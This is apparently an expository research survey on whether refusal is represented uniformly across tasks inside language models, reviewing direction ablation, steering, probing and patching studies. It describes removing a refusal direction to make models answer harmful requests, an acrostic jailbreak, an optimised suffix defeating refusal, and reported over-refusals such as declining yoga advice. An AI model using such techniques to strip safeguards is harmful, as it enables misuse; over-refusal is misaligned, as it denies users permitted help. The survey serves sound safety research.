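# Is refusal represented uniformly across tasks inside language models?

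## What would have to be the same for refusal to be uniform

A refusal is a reply in which a chat model declines to do what the user asked. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers fine-tune it to follow instructions and to refuse requests that could do harm. Most of this safety training and testing concerns written replies to plain requests, as Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior Beyond Text*. But people also use these models to translate, sort documents, take exams and operate software, and a model that declines a question in a chat window sometimes complies when the same words appear in another task.

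The sentence "How can I move money out of my employer's account without anyone noticing?" can appear in four different tasks. A user who asks it directly will usually get a refusal. If the user asks for a French translation, a compliant reply is the same question in French, with no advice. A tester can turn it into a multiple-choice question with four possible methods, so that the model only has to return a letter. The user can also reword it slightly as an order and give it to an agent (a model that can call software tools) with access to a payments system, where complying means transferring money. The wording is nearly the same in all four cases, but what counts as compliance and how much harm it causes differ greatly.

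### Content, task frame and two kinds of refusal

The sentence about the employer's account is the *content*, and the instruction around it (answer, translate, pick a letter, act) is the *task frame*. For *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) wrote twelve prompt templates, such as "translate the following sentence into Hindi" and "give a few keywords of the following passage", and filled the slot in each with other text, some innocent and some openly harmful. Prompts built this way let a researcher change either the content or the frame while keeping the other fixed.

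Whether a refusal is correct depends on both the content and the frame. Declining the direct question about the employer's account is a *harmful-refusal*, meaning the request ought to be refused. Declining to say whether the same sentence sounds positive or negative is an *over-refusal*, because a sentiment label doesn't help anyone steal. Many frames are less clear, and Maskey and colleagues judge them by their output. They see little reason to refuse when the output is bounded, such as a list of keywords, but regard refusal as defensible when the frame generates new text, such as the continuation of a passage, because that text can reproduce the harm. Other people would draw the line elsewhere. For measurement, where the line falls matters less than having one, since a study that pools the two kinds of refusal may be averaging over two different internal causes.

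### Where to look inside the model

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, cuts a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of several thousand numbers for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running vector as the *residual stream*. It begins as a fixed code for the token, and every layer reads it and adds something back. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the vector $x_i^{(l)}$ of token $i$ at layer $l$ changes in two steps:

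$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The attention part consists of several *heads*, which carry information from earlier tokens to this one. The MLP part consists of many *neurons*, which work on one token's vector at a time. Because everything enters by addition, the vector at any depth is a sum, and researchers can ask how much each head or neuron contributed to it. Individual coordinates carry no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read and write it, would not change the model's behaviour. This is partly why researchers look for directions in the space instead of single coordinates.

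Researchers also have to choose which token to read. They usually choose the *decision token*, the last token of the prompt before the model writes its first word. Chat software adds a few template tokens after the user's message, so the decision token is the last of these rather than the user's last word. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compare the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt. They locate harmfulness mainly at the end of the instruction and refusal at the end of the prompt. Two studies can therefore both report on "harm" but read different tokens. The problem gets worse across task frames, because the last token of the instruction may belong to the harmful sentence in one frame and to the harmless command in another.

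### Directions

Suppose $A$ and $B$ are two sets of prompts, say harmful and harmless ones. The *difference-in-means direction* at a given layer and token is

$$r = \mu_A - \mu_B = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{p \in A} x(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p \in B} x(p), \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}.$$

Its length gives the distance between the two averages, and $\hat r$ keeps only the orientation. The result is a *harm direction* if $A$ contains harmful prompts and $B$ harmless ones, and a *refusal direction* if $A$ contains refused prompts and $B$ answered ones. The literature uses these terms loosely. Arditi and colleagues call the contrast between harmful and harmless instructions a "refusal direction", which makes little difference in ordinary chat, where models refuse nearly all harmful instructions and answer harmless ones. The two contrasts differ once a model starts answering harmful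 requests. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) computes them separately and takes the refusal direction from harmful requests alone. However, if a model refuses almost all harmful requests in chat, there are too few answered ones to average.

Subtracting one set's average from the other's removes whatever the two sets have in common. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point for paired data. A harm direction from matched translation prompts therefore need not contain anything about translation.

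To see how far a single prompt lies along a direction, one takes the *projection*, which is one number:

$$s(p) = x(p) \cdot \hat{r}.$$

To compare two directions, one takes the *cosine similarity*:

$$\cos(r_1, r_2) = \frac{r_1 \cdot r_2}{\lVert r_1 \rVert \, \lVert r_2 \rVert}.$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so a cosine of 0.3 is low but still far above chance. Sampling noise keeps the cosine between two estimates of the same direction below 1, so Rodríguez and colleagues compare the cosine between the chat and tool directions with the cosine between directions estimated from two halves of the data from one setting.

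The ordinary cosine also gives equal weight to dimensions in which activations barely vary. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that a version weighted by the data's covariance predicted much better whether a truth detector from one domain would work in another. The cosine can also depend on the layer. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports a refusal signal for Bashkir that looks unrelated to the English one at the layer of comparison and peaks several layers later. Finally, a cosine of zero doesn't show that two directions work independently. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, show that intervening on one direction can disturb another at right angles to it.

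### Two tasks in two dimensions

Suppose a residual stream has only two coordinates. Chat prompts average $(0,0)$ if harmless and $(2,0)$ if harmful, while translation prompts average $(0,3)$ if harmless and $(2,3)$ if harmful. The harm direction is $(2,0)-(0,0)=(2,0)$ in chat and $(2,3)-(0,3)=(2,0)$ in translation, so the cosine between them is 1. Projected onto $\hat r=(1,0)$, the four averages are 0, 2, 0 and 2, which depend on harmfulness but not on the task.

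However, the harmful translation prompts are 2 units from the harmless translation prompts and 3 units from the harmful chat prompts, so a clustering algorithm will group them by task before it groups them by harm. Comparing positions instead of differences is also misleading, because the cosine between the points $(2,0)$ and $(2,3)$ is about 0.55 even though harm moves the prompts in both tasks identically. We should expect clusters by task from a model that represents which task it is doing, so these clusters don't show whether harm has a common direction.

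The example has a balanced mix of harmful and harmless prompts in both tasks. If the harmful prompts came mostly from one task, the pooled direction would partly reflect the difference between tasks.

### Reading a signal and interfering with it

A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, that researchers train on activations to detect a property such as harmfulness. They commonly score it by *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. In the example, a probe trained on chat would use the horizontal coordinate and would work on translation without retraining. Such transfer is good evidence that the information has a common form in both tasks.

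A probe trained on one task can get a high AUROC on another even if its scores differ in scale or offset between the two. AUROC depends only on rank order, so dividing every translation score by ten, or subtracting five from each, would leave the AUROC within translation unchanged. Failed transfer is inconclusive too. Ying and colleagues had probes that failed on each other's domains, but a probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one, so there was a common direction that the narrower training had missed. A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke a truth probe down into sparse autoencoder latents (learned features that approximately sum to the activation vector) and found little overlap between the latents the probe weighted most and those that the model's answer was sensitive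 to. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that difference-in-means directions were about as accurate as other probes and more causally involved in the output.

Questions of use call for intervention. *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha \hat{r}.$$

If adding a direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests in a task, then the direction is enough to cause refusal in that task, but this doesn't show that the model ordinarily refuses that way. Zhao and colleagues could produce refusals by adding either their harm direction or their refusal direction, and to tell the two apart they had to also ask the model whether the prompt could cause harm. Large additions also make the output incoherent, which doesn't count as refusal.

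*Directional ablation* removes the component along a direction and leaves the rest:

$$x \leftarrow x - (x \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}.$$

In the example, ablation sends the four averages to $(0,0)$, $(0,0)$, $(0,3)$ and $(0,3)$, so they still differ by task but no longer by harm. If refusals persist after ablation, the model may be using another direction, or later layers may be compensating. If refusals disappear, they depended on something along the ablated direction, but ablation may also have damaged more than refusal. Researchers usually check for this by ablating a random direction for comparison and measuring how much the model's predictions on harmless prompts change. The harmless prompts in the example average zero along the ablated direction, but in a real model they may not, and ablation can then produce activations that no prompt would. As one control, Gupta and colleagues remove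 the average activation from the direction before ablating it.

*Activation patching* copies an internal value from one prompt into the model's run on a matched prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of copying matters. Copying from a refused prompt into an answered one tests whether the value is sufficient to cause refusal, while copying the other way tests whether the original value was necessary. If either of two attention heads can trigger refusal alone, copying one head's value into the answered prompt causes refusal, but replacing one head's value in the refused prompt changes nothing. If refusal needs both heads, the results reverse.

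Patching also finds only the parts whose activity differs between the two prompts. Patching between a harmful and a harmless translation request can locate the parts that carry information about harm during translation. Patching between the direct question and the translation request locates the parts that respond to the frame, but it misses a harm detector that works identically in both. The useful test for uniformity is to patch between harmful and harmless prompts within each task, then compare the parts found across tasks.

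### Four things "uniform" can mean

Suppose the model in the example refuses chat prompts whose projection on the harm direction exceeds 1. Harmful chat prompts have a projection of 2, so the model refuses them. The table keeps the harmless translation prompts at $(0,3)$ and changes one thing about translation at a time.

| What differs in translation | Harmful translation prompts | Refuses when harm reading exceeds | Result |
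|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2, 3) | 1 | Refuses |
| Direction | (0, 5) | 1, along the vertical axis from (0, 3) | Refuses |
| Strength of signal | (0.5, 3) | 1 | Translates |
| Refusal threshold | (2, 3) | 2.5 | Translates |
| Causal components | (2, 3), written by other heads and neurons | 1 | Refuses |

*The same direction* means that harm, or refusal, moves the residual stream the same way in every task. The behaviour can match perfectly even when the direction differs, as the table shows, but a monitor built on the chat direction would then read zero on translations.

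*The same strength* means that harmful content moves the activations equally far. Strength can differ even when the direction is the same. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a model that shares harm detection across languages but has a harm axis about one and a half times as long in English as in the Indic languages.

*The same refusal threshold* means that an equal reading of harm leads equally often to refusal. Real models do not switch at a sharp line, so it helps to write the probability of refusal in task $t$ as a curve,

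$$P(\text{refuse} \mid s, t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k_t (s - \theta_t)}},$$

where $\theta_t$, the threshold, is the reading at which the model refuses half the time and $k_t$ sets how steep the curve is. Rodríguez and colleagues define their threshold by the same halfway point.

Strength and threshold are harder to separate than they appear in the table, because both are measured from a chosen zero point. Suppose translation shifts every prompt to the left, so that harmless ones average $(-1.5, 3)$ and harmful ones $(0.5, 3)$. The gap is still 2. On the raw scale, the model has the same threshold, 1, in both tasks, and harmful translations fall short of it. If we instead measure each prompt from the midpoint of its own task, harmful prompts read +1 in both tasks, but the threshold is 0 in chat and 1.5 in translation. From the same model and data, a researcher using the raw scale would report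 a weaker harm signal in translation, while one using midpoints would report a higher threshold. Both would be right, but a claim about thresholds is hard to interpret without knowing its zero point. Rodríguez and colleagues subtract each setting's own average when they need a reference that belongs to neither chat nor tools.

*The same causal components* means that the same heads and neurons produce refusal in every task. The residual stream is a sum, and different terms can add up to the same total. For example, a harm reading of 2 might consist of 1.5 from one head and 0.5 from another in chat, but come almost entirely from a group of neurons in translation. Every probe and every cosine at that layer would be identical in the two tasks. One head may also write along different directions in different tasks, because what it writes depends on what it reads. Only intervening on the components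 can show whether the same ones cause refusal in each task.

These four can vary separately, so a paper that finds refusal "universal" and one that finds it "task-dependent" may both be right about what they measured. Rodríguez and colleagues compared direction, transfer of AUROC, threshold and neurons between chat and tool use, and found that harm remained readable across the two settings but the threshold did not carry over. Each question also applies separately to the recognition of harm and to the step from recognition to refusal. The main positions differ on that step.

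On the shared-mechanism view, one internal signal leads to refusal in every task, so a model that translates a sentence it would not answer produces less of that signal when translating. On the separate-decision view, the model recognises harm in much the same way in every task, and a further step, which can vary with the task, determines whether it refuses. On the task-bound view, refusal forms within the model's representation of the particular task, so refusing to translate and refusing to answer are different internal events with similar wording.

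## The view that one shared mechanism produces refusal

The best evidence for the shared-mechanism view comes from Arditi and colleagues, who found that a single direction controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models. The models belong to five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and range from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

### One direction in thirteen models

For each model, the team took 128 harmful instructions from public test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They computed a difference-in-means direction at every layer and at every template token after the user's message. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidate directions.

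To choose among them, they needed a quick measure of refusal. Refusals usually open with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", so they added up the probability $P$ of the tokens that begin these phrases and took the log-odds:

$$m = \log \frac{P}{1-P}.$$

A positive $m$ means the model is more likely than not to open with a refusal. The team ablated each candidate and averaged $m$ over another 32 harmful prompts, then added it and averaged $m$ over 32 harmless ones. They kept the direction whose ablation gave the lowest $m$ on harmful prompts, provided that adding it made $m$ positive on harmless prompts and ablating it barely changed the model's predictions on them. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where ablating a direction might simply stop the model from printing the word "I". The candidates contrast harmful with harmless prompts, but the team chose among them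 by their effect on refusal. Arditi and colleagues leave open whether the chosen direction represents refusal, harm or danger.

The models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful instructions before ablation and far fewer afterwards. Adding the direction made them refuse more often on 100 harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. On another set of 159 harmful requests, ablation raised the share that got a harmful answer from 7% to 79% in Qwen 7B and from 8.5% to 78% in Qwen 72B. Ablation hardly changed general ability. Llama 3 70B scored 79.9% on the knowledge test MMLU before ablation and 79.8% after.

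Llama 2 fits this view less well. With its default system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message), ablation produced harmful answers to only 23% of requests in the 7B model and 4% in the 70B model. Without the system prompt, the figures were 80% and 63%. The default prompt tells the model to be safe, but giving the same prompt to Qwen made no significant difference. So in Llama 2, the system prompt can keep harmful answers rare even when the direction has been ablated. The evidence that the direction is sufficient for refusal also looks weak in Llama 3 70B, where adding it brought the average $m$ on harmless prompts to just 0.13, or roughly even odds of refusal.

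### Many kinds of harm, one signal

Many different computations can lead to the same outcome, so a single refusal direction doesn't require a single harm detector. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* interprets the single-direction result as a sequence in which the early and middle layers compute whether to refuse, the middle layers write the outcome to the residual stream, and later layers act on it. For a prompt about hugging, the feature with the most influence on refusal was one for sexual content.

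Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, has a circuit roughly like this. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output word, can trace a refusal back from its opening "I". When a user asks how to make a bomb, features for bombs combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb, which activate features for dangerous weapon requests. These last features, together with features that respond to user–assistant dialogue, activate general features for harmful requests and refusals, which make the opening "I" more likely.

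The specific features respond mostly to ordinary text, while the general ones typically respond to a user making a harmful request. Feature sets learned from pretraining text alone contain very few refusal features. Plausibly, pretraining teaches the model about many separate kinds of harm, and fine-tuning then connects them to a common signal.

That signal is probably wider than one number. Across 200 varied harmful prompts, several dozen features repeatedly influence Haiku's refusals, and they cluster weakly by meaning. (Haiku also declines questions about people it doesn't know, through a different set of features.)

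The refusal circuit seems to require a harmful request, not just a harmful subject. In one jailbreak, the user spells "bomb" with the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and asks Haiku how to make one. Haiku writes "BOMB" and begins to answer before it refuses. At the word "BOMB", the features for harmful requests are at most weakly active. Activating a feature for *making* a bomb at that point can trigger an immediate refusal, but activating general bomb features raises the chance of refusal only to about 6%. A translation prompt that mentions a bomb could therefore produce little of the common signal, because the user hasn't asked the model to make one.

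Arditi and colleagues found another way for a prompt to weaken the signal. They took harmful requests to Qwen 1.8B and appended a string optimised to defeat refusal. The eight attention heads that normally wrote most strongly to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the added text, and the projection on the direction fell close to its level on harmless prompts. They studied only one string in one model, but the result shows that refusal can fail even when the mechanism that produces it is intact.

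### The same direction in other languages

If refusal has a common mechanism, that mechanism should work across languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated Arditi's prompts into 13 languages and tested models from four families. Ablating the English direction sharply increased compliance with harmful requests in all of them. In three of the models, they also tried directions from German, Chinese and Thai. Ablating any of these brought compliance close to or above 90% in every language where the model had previously refused reliably. Adding a direction from English, German or Thai brought compliance near zero in most languages.

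The directions are nearly parallel, yet models refuse less often outside English. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 2% of the harmful requests in English, 29% in Korean and 83% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to weaker separation between harmful and harmless prompts along a shared direction. Their measure of cluster quality only partly supports this, since German scores far below English and also below Yoruba, yet the model refuses reliably in German. The individual prompts are better evidence. The activations of harmful requests that the model answered lay between the harmless and refused clusters, and shifting them toward the refused cluster made the model refuse nearly all of those requests.

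*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* repeats the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B, using languages in which the model is much less safe. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered.

| Direction ablated | English requests | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 25 | 88 | 92 |
| English | 100 | 100 | 98 | 99 |
| Belarusian | 93 | 96 | 90 | 97 |
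| Bashkir | 6 | 44 | 72 | 85 |
| Tajik | 33 | 72 | 89 | 92 |

The paper concludes that universality is a matter of degree and that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably control refusal in any language. The second claim is slightly too strong for Tajik, whose direction nearly triples compliance in Belarusian. The failures are also weaker evidence against a shared mechanism than they might seem, because a model that answers 88% of harmful requests in Bashkir offers few refusals from which to extract a direction. Removing the English direction still eliminates most of those few refusals.

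*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) looked for further shared directions in three models and 18 languages. It fitted five orthogonal directions that separated harmful from harmless prompts in English. The first also separated them in other languages, though in Qwen the margin was 5.3, compared with 9.7 in English. The other four had margins that were near zero or negative outside English, so *Minionese* describes cross-lingual refusal as effectively one-dimensional. The fitting procedure built in some decline by penalising any direction that separated the English prompts better than the one before it. But it also rewarded good separation in other languages, which the later directions still failed to achieve. Even the first direction barely separated the prompts in the languages with the least training data, such as Yoruba and Zulu.

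The shared direction does not extend to every part of the computation. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* examines Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through a few of many specialised subnetworks called experts. In the middle of the network, the harm directions for English and five Indian languages have cosine similarities of about 0.9. Adding the harm direction there at every step of generation made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of harmless ones. Of the ten experts most associated with harm in English, five to seven are also among the top ten in each Indian language at layer 11, but at most two are at the last layer. The same pattern of overlap appears in a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

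Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, reached a similar result with sparse autoencoder latents in three other models. Languages share safety latents most in the middle layers, although the latents predict harmful and harmless replies best in the late layers. In Llama and Qwen, but not in Gemma, the late safety latents also lie close to those that encode the prompt's language. The overlap figures are coarse because Upadhyaya and Sikdar compared only the top five latents per language. Still, the two studies together suggest that languages share a signal in the middle of the network, followed by partly separate mechanisms.

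Studies agree less about harm recognition. Ifebi and colleagues found angles of 40 to 65 degrees between the harm subspaces of English and other well-resourced languages, whereas the directions in Sarvam-30B were nearly parallel. The two results may not conflict, because Ifebi and colleagues studied different models and built their subspaces from probe weights, which can differ even when the average shift from harmless to harmful prompts is the same.

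### Why training might produce a shared mechanism

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work showing that models already refuse some harmful instructions before post-training, and that a refusal direction from the finished chat model also works in its base model. Safety training may need to change a model less to strengthen this existing response than to build a new one for each kind of request.

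A small calculation shows why a general signal would also win out during training. Suppose the training data cover $K$ kinds of harm equally often. Each harmful prompt activates a general harm feature and a feature for its own kind of harm, both with strength 1, and harmless prompts activate neither. The model's tendency to refuse is

$$z = w + v_k,$$

where $w$ is the weight on the general feature and $v_k$ the weight on the specific one. Both start at zero. Every harmful example pushes $w$ up, but only one in $K$ pushes up any given $v_k$, so gradient descent makes $w$ equal to $K v_k$. With ten kinds of harm, the general feature supplies ten elevenths of the tendency to refuse. A harm that never appeared in training then gets 91% of the full response.

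The same calculation gives a different result for tasks. Suppose every harmful training example is a direct request, and the model also has a feature that responds only to harmful direct requests. In training, this feature is active exactly when the general one is, so it gains the same weight. A familiar harmful request scores 10 + 10 + 1 = 21 units, and a direct request for a new kind of harm scores 20. A familiar harm inside a translation prompt scores only 11, because the direct-request feature is inactive. Real features differ in strength, and pretraining may have made the general one much stronger. But economy alone favours a mechanism that covers many *topics*, and favours one that covers many *tasks* only if the training data vary the task or the model already treats harm in different tasks alike.

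Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave in unrelated ones, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the effect appears even when training can change a weight matrix along only one direction, but that its cause remains contested. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow fine-tuning shifted activations in fairly similar ways on training prompts and unrelated test prompts, but that the resulting misbehaviour was uneven across questions. The analogy gives some reason to expect safety training to spread to new tasks, but little reason to expect it to spread evenly.

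### What the view predicts for a new task

If one mechanism produces all of a model's refusals, a refusal direction found in chat should also control refusal in translation, even if the model's safety training contained no translation prompts. Ablating the direction should remove any translation refusals, and adding it should make the model refuse to translate harmless text such as a weather report.

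Translation prompts may weaken the refusal signal, as Korean prompts seem to do in Llama, which would explain why the model translates harmful sentences that it would refuse to answer. If so, harmful sentences should have lower projections on the refusal direction in translation prompts than when asked directly, and raising those projections to the chat level should make the model refuse about as often as it does in chat. It would count against the shared-mechanism view if the model translated a harmful prompt whose projection was already at the chat level, or if ablating the refusal direction removed chat refusals but left some translation refusals in place.

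If one shared mechanism produces refusal, training a model to refuse more in chat should also make it refuse more in translation, even where refusal is a mistake, because the shared signal has no separate setting for each task.

### How far the evidence reaches

None of these experiments varies the task much. The five harmful training prompts that Arditi and colleagues print are direct requests for a guide to trespassing, a video tutorial on assault, ideas for a phishing scam, a computer virus and a guide to cheating in exams. Their topics and output formats vary, but complying always means producing harmful material. For validation and one of their two tests, the team also left out instructions that depend on accompanying context, which would have been closer to requests that involve harmful content as part of another task.

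At least two of the five printed harmless prompts involve supplied text. One asks for the syntax of a sentence, and another asks for the same kind of sentence in negative form. If text-processing tasks appear almost only among the harmless prompts, the direction could push against refusal whenever a user supplies text to process. Such an imbalance could distort a comparison between chat and translation. It can't account for the whole direction, though, because Ifebi and colleagues found a transferable one using harmless prompts that matched the harmful ones in structure and length.

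The multilingual studies have the same limit because they change the language of a request but not the task. Asking in Korean for instructions to build a bomb is the same task as asking in English, whereas asking for a Korean translation of that request is a different task. Transfer between languages shows that the direction doesn't depend on particular English words, which is only indirect evidence for uniformity across tasks.

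Arditi and colleagues also mention an earlier comparison across task formats that gave evidence against a shared mechanism. Panickssery and colleagues built a steering vector from multiple-choice answers, and it changed refusal in multiple-choice questions but not in long written replies. The vector may simply have captured the choice of an answer letter, but a direction that controls refusal in one format need not control it in another.

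## The view that harm recognition is shared but refusal is a separate decision

The separate-decision view holds only if a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply, or refuse a request it does not represent as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* provides the main evidence that this happens.

### Harm at one token, refusal at another

Zhao and colleagues noticed that chat models refuse significantly fewer harmful instructions when the template tokens after the user's message are missing. The model has processed the whole request by the last token of the instruction, so part of the computation that produces refusal seems to happen on the template tokens that follow.

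To compare the two positions, they collected plain instructions, without jailbreaks, and sorted them into four groups. Two groups were as one would hope: harmful instructions that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. The other two were mistakes: harmful instructions that it answered and harmless ones that it refused. They averaged the activations in each of the first two groups to get the centres $c_{\text{harmful, refused}}$ and $c_{\text{harmless, answered}}$, then measured which centre each mistake was closer to:

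$$b(x) = \cos(x, c_{\text{harmful, refused}}) - \cos(x, c_{\text{harmless, answered}}).$$

The model's mistakes help show whether a token mainly encodes harm or refusal. When the model answers a harmful instruction, $b$ should be positive if the token mainly encodes harm and negative if it mainly encodes refusal.

The mistakes (harmful instructions the model accepted and harmless ones it refused) were grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the instruction, but by the model's behaviour at the last token of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues also checked the neighbouring tokens, and only the last instruction token sorted both kinds of mistake by harmfulness in all their models (versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2).

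The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation for the pattern at the end of the prompt. The model may have misjudged those requests by that point, in which case the later token would still encode its judgment of harm, but that judgment would be wrong. They needed an intervention to rule this out.

One study used difference in means to compute a harm direction from the last instruction token and a refusal direction from the last prompt token. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them is only about 0.1. Yet adding either one causes refusals, so telling them apart requires a different test.

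### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

The *reply inversion* test separates harm recognition from refusal. The prompt describes what the user wants, asks whether it could cause harm, and tells the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so the model must answer affirmatively to report harm and use a refusal-like word to report none. The table shows the typical answers that Zhao and colleagues report.

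| What the user wants | Intervention | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | None | No |
| To make a cake | Add the harm direction | Certainly |
| To make a cake | Add the refusal direction | No |
| To make a bomb | None | Certainly |
| To make a bomb | Subtract the harm direction | No |
| To make a bomb | Add the refusal direction | No |

The harm direction changes the answer both ways, as expected if it encodes the model's judgement of the request. The refusal direction leads to "No" even for the bomb request, where a more cautious model would answer "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction mostly encodes a shallow signal to produce refusal words.

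That conclusion makes the cake result harder to interpret. If the refusal direction pushes the model towards the word "No", the model would answer "No" for the cake whether or not the direction also changed its judgement. So the test gives good evidence that the harm direction affects judgement, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't. Swapping the labels, so that "No" meant "harmful", would help separate the two effects.

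In a discussion of the paper, a reader raised the related objection that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. One of the authors replied that steering along the refusal direction produces words that mean refusal, in a form that depends on the context. The author expected that removing the instruction to answer "No" or "Certainly" would produce a mixture of refusals and negative answers.

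The test has also been hard to repeat. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that adding a harm direction flipped 33% of answers in Qwen2.5 14B and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. In a stricter test on Llama, which compared this direction with random ones of the same length, it flipped no answers and pushed them slightly towards "safe". The causal result therefore holds only in Qwen.

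Another problem with reading harm at the last instruction token is that this token is whatever word or punctuation mark ends the request. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured how much of the variation in harm projections could be explained by which token came last. In 71 of 75 training runs, the final token accounted for the projections, so the paper stopped using the harm direction as a comparison. Some signal remained, because with the average for each final token subtracted, projections from models trained with the same recipe still had a correlation of 0.74, about as high as for the refusal direction. The final token's influence matters even more across tasks, where that token may not belong to the harmful sentence.

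Two other results, from models that had stopped refusing, strengthen the case for the separation. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions left the harm signal largely unchanged. Some jailbreaks also lowered the refusal signal while leaving the harm signal high. Others lowered both, so a failure to refuse doesn't always mean that the model recognised the harm.

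Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, found a comparable split between earlier and later layers in models that save computation by skipping layers for some tokens. On one set of harmful requests, the unsafe-response rate was 8% for an ordinary Llama model and 42% for a version that could skip layers only in the second half of the network. Harmful intent was already detectable in earlier layers, yet running or skipping a single later layer could change whether the reply was safe. Running more layers sometimes made replies less safe, so the later layers don't all make refusal more likely.

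### The same harm signal in a story and in an instruction

If refusal is a separate decision, a harm signal of the same strength should have different effects in different tasks. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, tested something close to this in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They wrote 100 ambiguous prompts, half calling for a story and half for instructions, such as an effective way to silence someone. Then they steered the models along a harm direction and recorded whether each reply treated the prompt as sinister.

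Under steering, Llama's stories turned dark. A calm scene by the water acquired the smell of burning trash, and a beagle herding raccoons became a snarling beast. Under the same steering, the model declined to give instructions for silencing someone or making someone sleep. The steering method adjusts how much it adds for each prompt, aiming for a fixed reading on the harm probe, so the comparison comes close to holding that reading constant while changing the task, as a test of the refusal threshold requires.

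The totals are less tidy than the examples. The table converts the percentages that Wu and colleagues report into numbers of prompts.

| Model | Sinister readings after steering | Refusals among them | Replies with dark or harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 | 4 | 38 |
| Mistral 7B | 74 | 69 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96 | 90 | 6 |

Llama refused only four prompts in total, so the contrast between its stories and instructions is based on very few refusals. Mistral and Qwen refused many more. Even if they refused all 50 instructions, Mistral must also have refused at least 19 stories and Qwen at least 40. In those two models, a strong harm signal seems to lead to refusal in both tasks, as the shared-mechanism view predicts, while Llama fits the separate-decision view better.

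Wu and colleagues also argue from geometry. Their harm and refusal directions have a cosine of about −0.9 in early layers and close to zero in deep ones, which they interpret as an early reflex that gives way to two independent signals. But the way they construct the directions partly determines this result. Let $D_{\text{on}}$ be the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts in ordinary runs, and $D_{\text{off}}$ the same difference in runs with the heads most associated with refusal switched off. Their directions are approximately

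$$v_{\text{harm}} = D_{\text{off}}, \qquad v_{\text{refusal}} = D_{\text{on}} - D_{\text{off}}.$$

The refusal direction thus includes the negative of the harm direction. If switching off the heads only changed the length of the difference, the cosine would be exactly 1 or −1 whatever the two directions represented, so the behavioural results are stronger evidence than the cosine.

Adding the refusal direction to everyday instructions raised refusals from zero to 96% in Llama, 42% in Mistral and 18% in Qwen. The direction therefore controls refusal well in Llama but captures much less of it in Qwen, even though added harm led to refusal most reliably in Qwen.

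### What refusal takes from recognition

Reblitz-Richardson studies what input the separate refusal decision depends on in OLMo-3 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. OLMo-3 is especially useful because its developer, Ai2, releases copies of the model from different stages of training.

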